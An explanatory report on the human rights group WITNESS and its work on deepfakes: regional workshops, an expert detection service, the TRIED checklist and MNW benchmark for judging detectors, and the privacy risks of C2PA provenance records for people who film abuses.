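# WITNESS and its "Prepare, Don't Panic" work on deepfakes

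## What WITNESS is and why it said "prepare, don't panic"

WITNESS is a human rights organisation in Brooklyn, New York, that helps people film abuses and use the footage as evidence. Since 2018 it has also run a programme on media made or altered by artificial intelligence, under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". The programme had three tasks: checking suspect recordings, documenting where media comes from without endangering the people who film, and getting companies and governments to adopt rules. WITNESS based all three on the view that fake video is dangerous, and that exaggerated talk about it is also dangerous because it teaches people to doubt real footage.

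### From camcorders to deepfakes

In 1988 the musician Peter Gabriel took a Sony Handycam, one of the first small consumer camcorders, on a concert tour for Amnesty International and recorded people's accounts of abuse. Three years later a bystander with a Handycam filmed Los Angeles police beating Rodney King, and television stations around the world showed the tape. According to WITNESS's *Our Story*, the reaction gave Gabriel the chance to start WITNESS. It began in 1992 in partnership with the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, an American group now called Human Rights First. The Reebok Human Rights Foundation provided the first million dollars. WITNESS became independent in 2001.

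Work of this kind depends on viewers believing what a camera recorded. When deepfakes appeared in late 2017, commentators predicted an "infopocalypse" and the end of truth. Johnson (2020) recounts in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* that WITNESS took up the subject partly because of these predictions, since it had a lot to lose if people decided that no video was trustworthy.

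WITNESS is small for the scope of its work. It had about 35 staff in 2019, and it counts more than 570 partner groups since its founding. WITNESS's *Financial Statements* (2025) show that in the year to June 2025 it spent $7.7 million, about 70% of it on staff, and took in $4.9 million, down from $8.3 million the year before. Part of that fall is due to accounting, since WITNESS generally records a grant when the donor awards it, not when the money arrives. But it also cut jobs, and two donors supplied about 53% of its contributions. Its net assets of $11.5 million gave it some protection against a shortfall.

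The grants that are easiest to trace come from foundations and one government. The MacArthur Foundation's *WITNESS* page lists $750,000 over three years from 2024, and the Ford Foundation's *General support for strengthening the global use and governance of media technologies* is worth $400,000 over two years. The Danish foreign ministry had paid about $1.9 million by March 2025 towards a project that runs to the end of 2026. It is harder to tell whether technology companies pay for any of the work, because WITNESS lists "corporate funds" among its sources of income but names no company. The answer matters because WITNESS presses technology companies for rules and also works with them, for instance in C2PA, a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft and others founded to write a technical standard for recording where media comes from.

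Sam Gregory, who started the deepfakes programme, joined WITNESS in 2000 and was executive director for his last three and a half years. WITNESS announced his departure, effective 28 August 2026. On 22 October it named Polly Fields as interim executive director while the board looks for a permanent one. Fields had sat on the board for seven years and had earlier founded the Dropbox Foundation.

### The terms

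Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, though some writers use the word for any deceptive synthetic media.

Plenty of misleading video is made without AI. Somebody posts an old clip under a new caption, trims a scene, or changes the speed. WITNESS calls these videos "shallowfakes". In India, somebody cut the closing educational message from a staged film about child abduction. People mistook the rest for a real kidnapping, and mobs lynched innocent strangers. In the United States, somebody slowed down a video of the politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk.

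The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage that people's awareness of fakes gives to someone who calls real evidence fake. An officer filmed beating a prisoner can gain this advantage without forging anything, just by saying "that's a deepfake" to an audience willing to believe it.

Detection means examining a file for signs that AI made or altered it. Provenance is a record of where a file came from, how it was made and how it was changed.

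### One meeting, then six more countries

On 11 June 2018, WITNESS and First Draft, a misinformation project at Harvard, brought together thirty technologists, researchers, journalists and human rights investigators. WITNESS's published summary of the meeting, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), contains most of the reasoning behind the slogan.

The argument for preparing rather than panicking starts from the continuity between deepfakes and older kinds of misleading photos and videos. Investigators could already debunk many recycled photos in thirty seconds with a reverse image search, yet the same photos would still turn up years later in other crises. They had no good equivalent for video and had to search with still thumbnails. Platforms could therefore do a great deal of good by building reverse video search, a mundane tool that investigators had long wanted,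 whatever became of deepfakes. The technical outlook was also fairly reassuring. Detection was then easier than forgery, and some researchers expected it to keep up as long as they had examples of each new kind of fake to train on, though others disagreed.

Participants distinguished the ability to fake an event from the inability to prove that a real one happened, and WITNESS recorded in its summary the view that the second was more worrying. Participants also saw that detection could make it harder to prove that real events happened. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a platform that receives ten million genuine videos a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them as fake.

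People in the room who worked at platforms or with vulnerable communities thought the stakes were too high for calm, because faked content was already setting off communal riots and a single convincing fake of a politician might do enormous harm. Others worried that governments could use deepfakes as an excuse to restrict speech or throttle the internet. The group expected well-funded courts and slow, careful investigations to cope in the long run, but was less confident about dealing with fast-moving rumour.

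The organisers also noted that the people missing were mainly those from Africa, Asia and Latin America, whom WITNESS now calls the Global Majority. WITNESS then held workshops in those regions, in São Paulo in July 2019, Pretoria that November and Malaysia in March 2020. After the pandemic it held further workshops in Nairobi and Bogotá, and then one in Bangkok. The Bogotá workshop brought together over 25 people from South America and Mexico (WITNESS, 2023), and the Bangkok workshop had more than 40 participants (WITNESS, 2024).

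Activists in Pretoria feared their own governments, WITNESS (2019) reported, and hardly discussed the scenario common in American debate at the time, in which a foreign power fakes a senior official. They worried that police might doctor footage so that a person they had shot appeared to be armed. This fear had a precedent in South Africa, where investigators found that officers had planted weapons beside the bodies of striking miners killed by police at Marikana in 2012. Participants also feared incitement more than deception, since fake videos had already stoked attacks on Nigerian businesses in South Africa. Many were wary of laws against false information, because such laws let the government decide what is false.

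Priorities differed elsewhere. According to WITNESS's *Deepfakes* report on the São Paulo meeting, journalists there expected so many fakes that they would overwhelm fact-checkers, and they considered deepfake detection a luxury while nobody could run a reverse video search from WhatsApp. Participants in the Malaysian workshop ranked a "zero trust" world as their top concern, and their most specific fear was sexualised attacks on women who work as activists and journalists, according to WITNESS's *Workshop report from 1st regional meeting*. After the Nairobi workshop, Vazquez Llorente, Castellanos and Agunwa (2023) found that shallowfakes were still the main concern of people in frontline human rights work.

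WITNESS emphasizes how consistent these answers were, but the groups were small, WITNESS chose who came, and at the early workshops its staff briefed participants on deepfakes before asking them to rank the threats. The meetings are good evidence of what experienced people feared and why, but they cannot show how often any of it happened.

### Twelve things to do

WITNESS summarised its position in a list, "Twelve things we can do now to prepare for deepfakes", on its *Prepare, Don't Panic* programme page. WITNESS doesn't specify who is responsible for most of the twelve, so this report groups them by who would have to act.

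Two of the recommendations are for anyone who talks about deepfakes in public. The first is to use calmer language, treating the technology as an evolution of old problems and recognising that alarming words cause many of the harms people fear. The second is to name the harm already under way, which is sexual abuse and bullying. A separate recommendation is that political parties and campaign groups have ethical standards for their own use of synthetic media.

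Four recommendations are for researchers and policymakers, who should base responses on human rights and include people from all over the world; model threats from a global perspective; build on what fact-checkers and open-source investigators already know; and study how to explain to the public manipulation that people can't see. Two more concern newsrooms and civil society groups, which need a better understanding of the threat, access to experts, and an agreed way to coordinate with platforms.

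The last three concern technology companies. One is about what the public does and doesn't want from platforms and toolmakers. Another is a demand for worldwide access to detection, and for as much investment in detection as in synthesis. The third is about the systems that companies build to authenticate media, and whom those systems will exclude or silence.

This is a loose programme. Verbs like "promote", "support" and "shape" don't commit anyone to anything, and on platforms, WITNESS asks "us" to work out our demands before it asks companies to act. The only demand an outsider could check with figures is that investment in detection match investment in synthesis, and WITNESS set no deadline for it.

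### A confession in Myanmar

In March 2021, weeks after the coup in Myanmar, a military television channel broadcast a video of Phyo Min Thein, a detained politician from Yangon. In it, he confessed to visiting the country's deposed leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and giving her silk, dollars and gold bars. His face looked distorted and his voice sounded wrong. According to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?*, many viewers concluded that the army had mapped his face onto somebody else, and the historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, wrote that it did not sound like him at all.

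Some people turned to detection software, which made things worse. According to Tech Monitor's *How to win the war on deepfakes*, one detector, Deepware, rated the video a deepfake with 98% certainty, while another company, Sensity, found that it was not. Forensic experts WITNESS consulted could not be sure. Gregory came to think that the video was a forced confession and that compression had produced the odd visual traces, as he told the news site Coconuts in *Is this guy for real?* He then wrote an article about the case for WIRED, which WITNESS (2021) introduced in a post saying the video "probably wasn't a deepfake".

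The case supports WITNESS's argument because everybody asked whether the recording was a deepfake, which was the wrong question. If Gregory is right, the recording was genuine, but the confession in it was still worthless as evidence. A detector looks for traces of synthesis, so it cannot find a threat made off camera. The people who raised the false alarm were sincere and had good reason to distrust the army.

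People can just as easily have sincere doubts about real footage. In *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of 'Deepfake'*, Gregory (2021) described a woman who filmed her exercise class as a military convoy arrived behind her to begin the coup. Amateur sleuths argued for days over whether she had used a green screen. In a passage that appears in Pixel Envy's *The Deepfake Danger Is Less About the Videos Themselves*, Gregory also wrote that some of Donald Trump's supporters dismissed his concession speech as a deepfake.

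### Was the calm justified?

There were serious reasons to panic in 2018. Convincing forgery used to take money and skill, and the new tools required less of both. People are bad at spotting faked video. A correction also can't help someone a mob has already killed, and a fake released just before a vote may not be corrected in time. If one successful fake can do that much harm, several quiet years are little evidence that the danger is small. One of the 2018 participants' scenarios was a fake released during the silence period before polling day, and something close to it happened in Slovakia in September 2023, with an audio recording of the politician Michal Šimečka.

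*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a 2024 election, the disaster that most people had in mind, even though countries including the United States, India and Indonesia voted that year. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than automated detectors, caught most of the fakes that did circulate. Meanwhile, deepfakes were doing growing harm outside elections. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that tracks child abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes spread through more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. An employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic.

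Detection research focused mostly on public figures instead. Raza sorted 438 papers on detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures, and one dealt with sexual images that people make of their peers.

The election finding is narrow, because a fake can drive a woman out of politics or take up a newsroom's week without changing who wins. Years of warnings may also be part of why journalists were ready. Raza treats audio separately, and concedes that where synthetic media plausibly did affect a vote, it was audio. Even so, the record supports WITNESS more than the dire predictions of 2018. WITNESS listed sexual abuse second among its concerns when much of the field was focused on fakes of presidents. It did less well on fraud. The 2018 summary mentions faked personal voice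 recordings as a new threat, but none of the twelve recommendations deals with scams.

The liar's dividend is harder to count, and the best evidence for it comes from experiments. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal involving a politician, then a response the researchers had invented. In some versions, the politician falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or rallied supporters against the other side. Both tactics raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did when the scandal was reported in text, but they mostly failed when it was shown on video.

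That is somewhat reassuring about video. But the experiments had Americans judge American politicians, a very different situation from a Burmese activist trying to convince a foreign newsroom. The result also depends on people trusting what they see, and the experiments predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026.

Those generators have made parts of the original case outdated. In 2019 WITNESS told its Pretoria audience that deepfakes were not yet widespread. WITNESS reported that in 2026 the Brazilian fact-checkers Aos Fatos found at least 50 TikTok videos, with millions of views between them, in which voters who did not exist gave street interviews and testimonials about presidential candidates. After a glacial collapse sent floods through Nepal that August, fact-checkers had to deal simultaneously with AI-generated disaster footage, recycled clips from other disasters and genuine footage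 that people took for AI. It is hard to call that a mere evolution, and the 2018 view that detection is easier than forgery is no longer a sound basis for policy.

The advice holds up better than the forecast. Viewers disbelieved genuine film of the Nepal floods because they had learned to expect fakes, and telling them again that they can believe nothing would only have added to their disbelief. But WITNESS has not entirely followed its first recommendation. Its *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), an account of a meeting with governments, newsrooms and humanitarian groups, says that information integrity has become "the mother of all the battles" and that the opportunity to act together may soon pass.

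## Checking a suspect recording and judging the detection tools

Two detectors produced opposite results for the Myanmar confession, and most of the people arguing over it had no forensic expert to ask. In March 2023 WITNESS set up a service for such cases, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send it recordings they can't verify themselves, and WITNESS passes them to media forensics specialists. According to WITNESS's report on detection tools, *TRIED* by anlen and Wojciak (2025), more than forty experts donate their time and detection models.

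### From submission to finding

The Force is meant as a last resort. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, people should first cross-reference the content and verify its source, and only then turn to detection tools. In *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, WITNESS described the Force's cases as "some of the most difficult deepfake cases".

Experts often receive a poor copy of the file. In one case, fact-checkers wanted to know about a WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, supposedly planned to disrupt an election. They had only a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device. Messaging apps compress files and can change their metadata, and re-recording removes still more of the information that detectors use.

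Several teams may examine the same file, each with its own software, and then interpret the results. They ask whether ordinary editing could have set off the detector, or whether an impersonator could have made the recording without AI. Some teams decline files that are too degraded, as they did with a video that supposedly showed the Philippine president snorting cocaine. Once, a human rights group sent footage so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it and relied on their tools alone. After the analysis, WITNESS rewrites the technical findings in plain language, including whatever limited the analysis, so that a fact-checker can publish them.

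WITNESS has since sorted past cases under three labels. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) defines "likely manipulated" as cases where the experts found evidence of AI manipulation, and "likely authentic" as cases where they looked for such evidence and found none. "Inconsistent" means they could not reach a conclusion, for instance because of heavy compression or an unfamiliar language.

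### Tehran, Georgia and Ghana

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Somebody had played security-camera footage on a monitor and filmed the screen. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) uses the clip to explain two obstacles. Filming the screen had stripped the original metadata and blurred the digital traces that detectors rely on. Many detectors are also designed to examine faces, so they are no help with an explosion in a street. Wojciak and anlen don't say whether the clip is authentic, so it is useful as evidence about the tools but not about the strike.

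The Georgian case concerned a video submitted as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters. A detection tool flagged it as AI. The experts found that the tool had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle, which an editor had added to draw attention to part of the scene. A detector can correctly detect an edit and still mislead people about whether the edit matters. Their finding removed a reason to doubt evidence against protesters, which is some sign that the Force doesn't simply find what activists would like.

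Before Ghana's 2024 election, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's candidate for vice-president, was recorded telling small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged the country's forests and rivers. The recording was real, and it spread within minutes. According to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), his campaign team dismissed it as doctored, while anlen and Wojciak attribute the denial to the candidate himself.

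Ghanaian journalists did a good deal of checking before they asked for help. A sign-language interpreter had stood on the stage, so the broadcaster GHOne asked two other interpreters what the signs meant and got two different answers. Journalists also compared uploads filmed from several angles and heard the same words in each. Four expert teams, two of which ran detectors, then examined the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation. All four argued that the AI of the time could not produce a full-body fake from several angles with synchronized lips, sound and hands.

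That was a good argument in 2024, but it weakens as video generators improve. The matching uploads are stronger evidence, particularly if different people filmed them. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that the campaign went quiet after the findings. They also report that politicians falsely claiming that real recordings were fake made up a third of the cases that reached the Force in 2024. Agunwa works for WITNESS, so this is an insider's account, but it suggests that the liar's dividend takes up a lot of the experts' time.

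### Why authenticity is harder to show

One clear trace of synthesis can be enough to show that a recording is manipulated, but to show that it is authentic, experts have to rule out every way it might be false. A detector may find nothing because the recording is real, because it came from a generator the detector wasn't trained on, or because compression removed the traces of a fake. The recording may also be false in a way that doesn't involve AI.

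When a Georgian cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, appeared to withdraw his support for protests in a leaked call, fact-checkers needed to know both whether AI had made the voice and whether it was his, since a human impression would show no signs of AI. Experts can compare a recording with genuine samples of the speaker. In a case involving the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team cloned his voice with AI to see how the clone differed from the leaked recording. In the Morales case, a Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording was genuine by analyzing its speech rhythm and grammar.

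This makes "likely authentic" the weakest of the three labels. By the published definition, it means that the experts searched for signs of manipulation and found none, so its reliability depends on how good the search was. A journalist who reports the label as proof that an event happened is claiming more than the experts did.

### The 36% figure

Advanced detection tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, which gives percentages but no total. WITNESS's launch statement, *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, refers to "over 40 real-world cases", and the conference version of anlen and Wojciak's *TRIED* (2026) says the cases date from between March 2023 and April 2025. The smallest total that fits every percentage in the overview is 64, which would mean 23 failures, but that is only an inference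 from rounded figures.

The figure comes from a small set of unusually hard cases, so it isn't a general error rate for deepfake detectors. An ordinary newsroom sees easier clips but has worse tools, so its error rate could be higher or lower. The figure also measures only the tools, not the service as a whole. In a third of cases the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts. When detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier supposedly giving a Nazi salute, manual checks established that the picture was authentic.

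Audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. According to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, the Force looked at dozens of clips in its pilot year and chose six for deep investigation, four of which were audio fakes. Investigators can search for earlier copies of a photograph but not of an invented phone call, so they depend more on detectors for audio, even though background noise and overlapping voices make detectors less reliable.

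WITNESS calls the wider problem the "detection equity gap", the difference between how well detectors work in good conditions and how well they work for the people who most need them. Detectors easily handled a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president because he faced the camera and spoke clearly, with no background noise. They failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war because radio sounds different from the audio they were trained on. Experts had similar trouble with Khmer and Libyan dialects of Arabic. Popular training sets also consist largely of white faces, which makes detectors more likely to label the faces of people who aren't white as fake.

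Free detection tools don't replace expert analysis. Mexican journalists ran a genuine photograph and a deepfake made from it through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector flagged the genuine photograph as manipulated. The Force's experts, using better software, concluded that the other image was the fake.

### Why a score is not a verdict

Most detectors return a number, like the 98% that Deepware gave the Myanmar confession. The chance that a clip is fake depends on both this score and how common fakes are among the clips people check, so a score of 98% doesn't necessarily mean a 98% chance that the clip is fake.

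A detector's flags are less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 95 of the fakes and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 real clips. The company that sells it can truthfully advertise that it catches 95% of fakes, but only 95 of its 185 flags, or about 51%, are right. If half of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same detector would catch 475 and wrongly flag 50, so about 90% of its flags would be right.

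People who document abuses will mostly be checking real footage, so the first calculation is closer to their situation. Wrongly flagging real footage as fake also harms them more, because it gives the accused a technical-looking reason to dismiss the evidence.

### TRIED: what to ask about a detector

In 2025 WITNESS drew on its experience to create a checklist called TRIED, for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. To develop it, anlen and Wojciak studied the Force's cases, interviewed its experts and the fact-checkers who used it, and reviewed existing ways of evaluating detectors. They arrived at six criteria, which anyone choosing a tool can turn into questions.

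| Criterion | A question for the seller | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world performance | Have you tested it on compressed clips from messaging apps? | Music and compression defeated detectors on a leaked Nigerian conversation |
| Explanation | Does it show which part of the file looks synthetic, and why? | Fact-checkers often could not interpret confidence scores |
| Accessibility | Can our staff afford it and run it without programming? | A fact-checker found a voice tool unusable without knowledge of Python |
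| Fairness | How does accuracy change with language and skin colour? | A detector could not process the language of a Sudanese recording |
| Durability | When did you last update it, and will you withdraw it if updates stop? | Some of the Force's teams had to update their models for noisy audio |
| Fit with other checks | What do we learn if the result is inconclusive? | Manual checks settled the Ukrainian photograph |

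The full checklist has 59 scored statements, and developers fill it in for their own tools. "Yes" earns three points, "to do" with a justification earns two, and "no" with a justification earns one. The maximum score is 177, and anlen and Wojciak call a tool "truly effective" if it scores above 143.

The questions are better than the scoring. A developer who answered "to do" to everything, with a sentence of justification each time, would score 118 points, enough to be rated "moderately effective". No statement requires a minimum level of accuracy, so a well-documented detector that is often wrong could also score well. Buyers would do better to read the justifications and ignore the total.

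### The MNW benchmark

To measure a detector's accuracy, testers need files whose origin they know. WITNESS, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Northwestern University assembled such a collection, the MNW benchmark, and released it in July 2025. They took small samples from many generators, whereas many older test sets contained large numbers of fakes from a few. They did this because each generator leaves its own traces, and a detector that recognises one generator's traces may miss another's. The benchmark includes 250 images from each of 43 image generators and ten videos from each of 27 video systems.

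For audio, they produced 250 short clips with each of 40 speech-generation methods. They then made three altered copies of every clip, one with electronic noise, one with background sounds and one with its speed changed, for a total of 40,000 clips. When they needed a voice to imitate, they used recordings of 206 dead people, whom the rules on research with human subjects don't cover. They also added images designed to fool detectors. WITNESS contributed recordings from the Force, with the experts' labels.

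The synthetic audio is still very unlike a leaked phone call. Half of the clips last under 2.7 seconds, and the texts come from a collection of English speech, so this part of the benchmark can't show whether a detector works in Khmer. A more basic limit is that the files the partners generated are all synthetic, so a detector that called everything fake would score perfectly on them. Some of the recordings from WITNESS are labelled likely authentic, which would expose such a detector, but those labels are expert opinions based partly on other detectors.

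Roca and colleagues advise organisations not to use the benchmark to choose a commercial product. They forbid developers to train on it but admit they can't prevent this, and a detector trained on the test data would get a misleadingly high score. They repeat the advice in the journal version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (2026). The 2025 paper introduces the data without ranking any detectors. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026.

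Tests on fakes that people have circulated are more useful to a buyer, although they age quickly. anlen and Wojciak cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes from that year, on which both open-source and commercial detectors did poorly. The open-source ones improved significantly after researchers retrained them on similar material. Developers can therefore fix much of the problem, but only while someone keeps supplying new examples. Those results are now dated, and the evidence for 2026 is weaker. It comes from OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Brazilian study. The study found at least 40 viral political images and videos made with AI between February and June, and detection tools frequently missed them.

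### The Nepal floods and the Brazilian election

On 22 September 2026, WITNESS released a report on verification after the Nepal floods. It covers the limits of AI detection, technology companies' growing role in deciding what is real, and the continuing need for human investigators.

Detectors did work on some of the flood footage. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, asked the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in India for help investigating a clip that blamed a collapsed dam for the disaster. All five detectors the unit ran identified the video as AI-generated, and the unit's own examination agreed. The unit is separate from the Force and was closer to the event, but it used the same method.

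Other fact-checks relied on a company's own verification tool. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, ran a pair of before-and-after pictures of a Nepalese town through OpenAI's tool, which found a hidden watermark showing that OpenAI's software had made both. A watermark is much firmer evidence than a detector's score, but fact-checkers can use it only if the generator's maker adds it and lets them check for it. A picture without a watermark may still be synthetic.

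Most of the fabrications were not made with AI, according to Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*, so an AI detector could not have exposed many of the false clips. A good detector will correctly find no AI in old footage of a different flood, and a careless user will take that as confirmation that the clip shows the current one. Some people claimed that the flood itself was a hoax. Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax* answered them with satellite images, seismic data, security-camera footage and reports from journalists on the scene. Outside evidence like this helps show that a recording is authentic, and there is plenty of it after a large disaster but usually not after a beating in a police cell.

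Two days after the Nepal report and ten days before the first round of Brazil's election, WITNESS announced the first regional version of the Force, which brings together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts. A local version made sense because experts on the global service had repeatedly said that unfamiliarity with a language or its politics limited their work, and only 14% of the service's cases had come from Latin America.

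The volume of AI-made content makes checking difficult. AI-made false content in Brazil more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026) reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa counted 1,423 AI-made election posts between 16 August and late October 2026, 54% of them unlabelled.

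Most of those posts would not need a forensic team, but if one in twenty did, that would be 71 cases in ten weeks, probably more than the global Force analysed in its first two years. The Ghanaian speech alone occupied four teams. The global network had about 40 experts in its pilot year and "over forty" in 2025, all of them volunteers. A volunteer network that has barely grown can't keep up with demand. Regional teams can add a little capacity, and expert review can go further if fact-checkers learn to settle more cases themselves and each published analysis helps them with the next. Whether the Brazilian service managed this depends on how many clips fact-checkers sent it and how often they got an answer before people voted.

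## Recording where media comes from without exposing the people who film

Experts can seldom prove from a finished file that it is authentic. Provenance systems instead have the phone or camera record details such as the time, the place and the device at the moment of filming, and keep that record with the file. With such records, the Ghanaian journalists could have checked quickly whether anybody had altered the footage of the speech. But the details that make footage credible could also help police find the person who filmed it.

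### How a C2PA record works

The leading standard for these records comes from C2PA. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a compatible camera. The camera writes statements about the picture, called assertions, which can include the camera model, the GPS location and a thumbnail.

One assertion contains a hash of the photograph, a short string that software calculates from the file. Repeating the calculation on the same file gives the same string, and any change to the picture produces a different one. A checker can therefore tell if someone has attached the assertions to another picture.

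The camera then lists the assertions and signs the list with a private key, which stays secret. Anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues a certificate that vouches for the key's owner. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to certify makers of hardware and software, and C2PA (2025) describes a similar list for services that time-stamp signatures. The time stamp shows that the camera's certificate was valid when it signed, even if the certificate later expires. The camera stores the whole package in the image file. These packages are publicly called Content Credentials.

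If someone crops the photograph in a compatible program, the old hash no longer matches. The program makes a new record with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature, and keeps the old record. A viewer who opens the file in a checking tool can see which device signed the original, which program signed the new version, and which edits the program listed.

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record's statements about a file, and that nobody has changed the statements or the file since. The signer is normally a device or a program, not a person. The record does not prove that the scene is true, and C2PA warns in its harms assessment that an image with a valid record can still be misinformation. Myanmar's army could have filmed its prisoner's confession with a C2PA camera and produced a valid record.

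### When a platform removes the record

The record is data attached to the file, so a platform can easily lose it when recompressing a video. C2PA provides two ways to find it again. A toolmaker can embed the record's identifier in the picture as an invisible watermark. Software can also calculate a fingerprint from how the content looks or sounds. Unlike a hash, which changes completely when anything in the file changes, this fingerprint stays similar across near copies of a video. A checker can use either the watermark or the fingerprint to look up the record in an online repository.

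Both links are weaker than a hash. A fingerprint that tolerates compression may also tolerate a small, important edit, and by C2PA's definition fingerprints are not statistically unique. Even after a successful lookup, the compressed copy doesn't match the original hash, so someone still has to compare the two versions. The lookup also works only if someone has put the record in a repository, which adds another place it can leak from.

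### One clip of police violence

Suppose an activist films officers beating a man. She blurs a bystander's face on her laptop and posts the clip through a messaging app.

| Step | What the record should keep | What it could reveal | What she must be able to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She films | The hash, the time and the phone's signature | Her exact position and her phone's identifying number | Her name, the number and the location |
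| She blurs the face | The fact that she blurred part of the picture | The bystander's face, if a thumbnail shows it | The thumbnail |
| She exports the clip | A new hash and the editing program's signature | Her name, if the program adds account details | All account details |
| She posts it | A way back to the record | Details she deleted, if a repository holds an older record | Storage in any repository |

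Blurring a face in the video doesn't change a thumbnail in the phone's original record. C2PA lets the editing program delete the thumbnail or location from that record without invalidating the rest, which C2PA calls redaction. The program must note the removal, and viewers can usually tell what type of information was removed. The program may not delete the list of edits or the original hash.

The ban on deleting the hash lets the activist protect the bystander in the public version without giving up the evidence. If she keeps the unedited clip somewhere safe, she can later give it to a court, which can confirm that it is the file her phone signed.

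A filmmaker's own name is harder to protect because she may not know it is in the file. In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which uses seven invented scenarios to show how records of where media comes from could expose people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells the one about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software, by default, uses an identity add-on to attach her account details to every file she exports. The switch to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. When she sends a clip anonymously to a press freedom group, the file still contains her name.

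Some of the traces are left outside the file. If the activist's phone contacts a server for a time stamp, the server may log her device, her location and when she signed the clip. A person who later checks the clip may leave a similar log. WITNESS found no consent mechanism or opt-out for this logging in the specification. An activist in serious danger could reasonably decide to film without a provenance record.

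If the messaging app strips the record, people who see her clip there can't use it to check where the clip came from. She would do better to send the signed file directly to a newsroom or lawyer and use the post only for publicity.

### What WITNESS asked for

WITNESS was building tools of this kind before deepfakes existed. In 2013, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, released InformaCam, an app that collected data about each photo or video and signed it. The app is now called ProofMode. By 2019, several companies were promoting similar tools as the answer to deepfakes, with slogans such as "fake video solved".

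WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) draws on 21 interviews and examines what would happen if everybody came to expect a tick, or checkmark, on authentic media. Several of its 14 dilemmas concern people whom authentication tools would exclude because they have an old phone, a modified operating system, or poor internet and GPS reception. Others concern surveillance, courts that might start demanding technical proof, and viewers who might take a tick as an endorsement. One company was already working with American police to authenticate footage from officers' body cameras. An officer would then have certified video of a confrontation, while a protester would have only an ordinary phone clip.

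WITNESS wanted people to be free to use the tools or not, without suffering for their choice. It also extended its slogan to "Prepare, don't panic, but don't over prepare, either".

A few months later Gregory co-wrote a white paper for the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times had launched. His co-authors came mostly from technology companies and broadcasters, according to the Initiative's *CAI Achieves Milestone*. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) says the design did not require anyone's identity, let people remove sensitive details, and included a workflow for civilian witnesses. WITNESS complained that nobody had decided who would govern the list of trusted signers, and that outsiders had no way to audit the tools.

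C2PA launched in February 2021 and built on this work. WITNESS joined early and became co-chair of C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force, where it led an assessment that identifies 38 potential harms and draws partly on WITNESS's regional workshops. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* has an entry on police who combine C2PA data with other sources to infer that somebody is suspicious.

The C2PA specification includes three of WITNESS's main demands. C2PA describes use of the standard as opt-in. The standard doesn't require a person's identity, and C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* adds that the assertions under C2PA's control have contained no explicit personal data since version 2.0. The redaction rules are detailed enough for a developer to follow.

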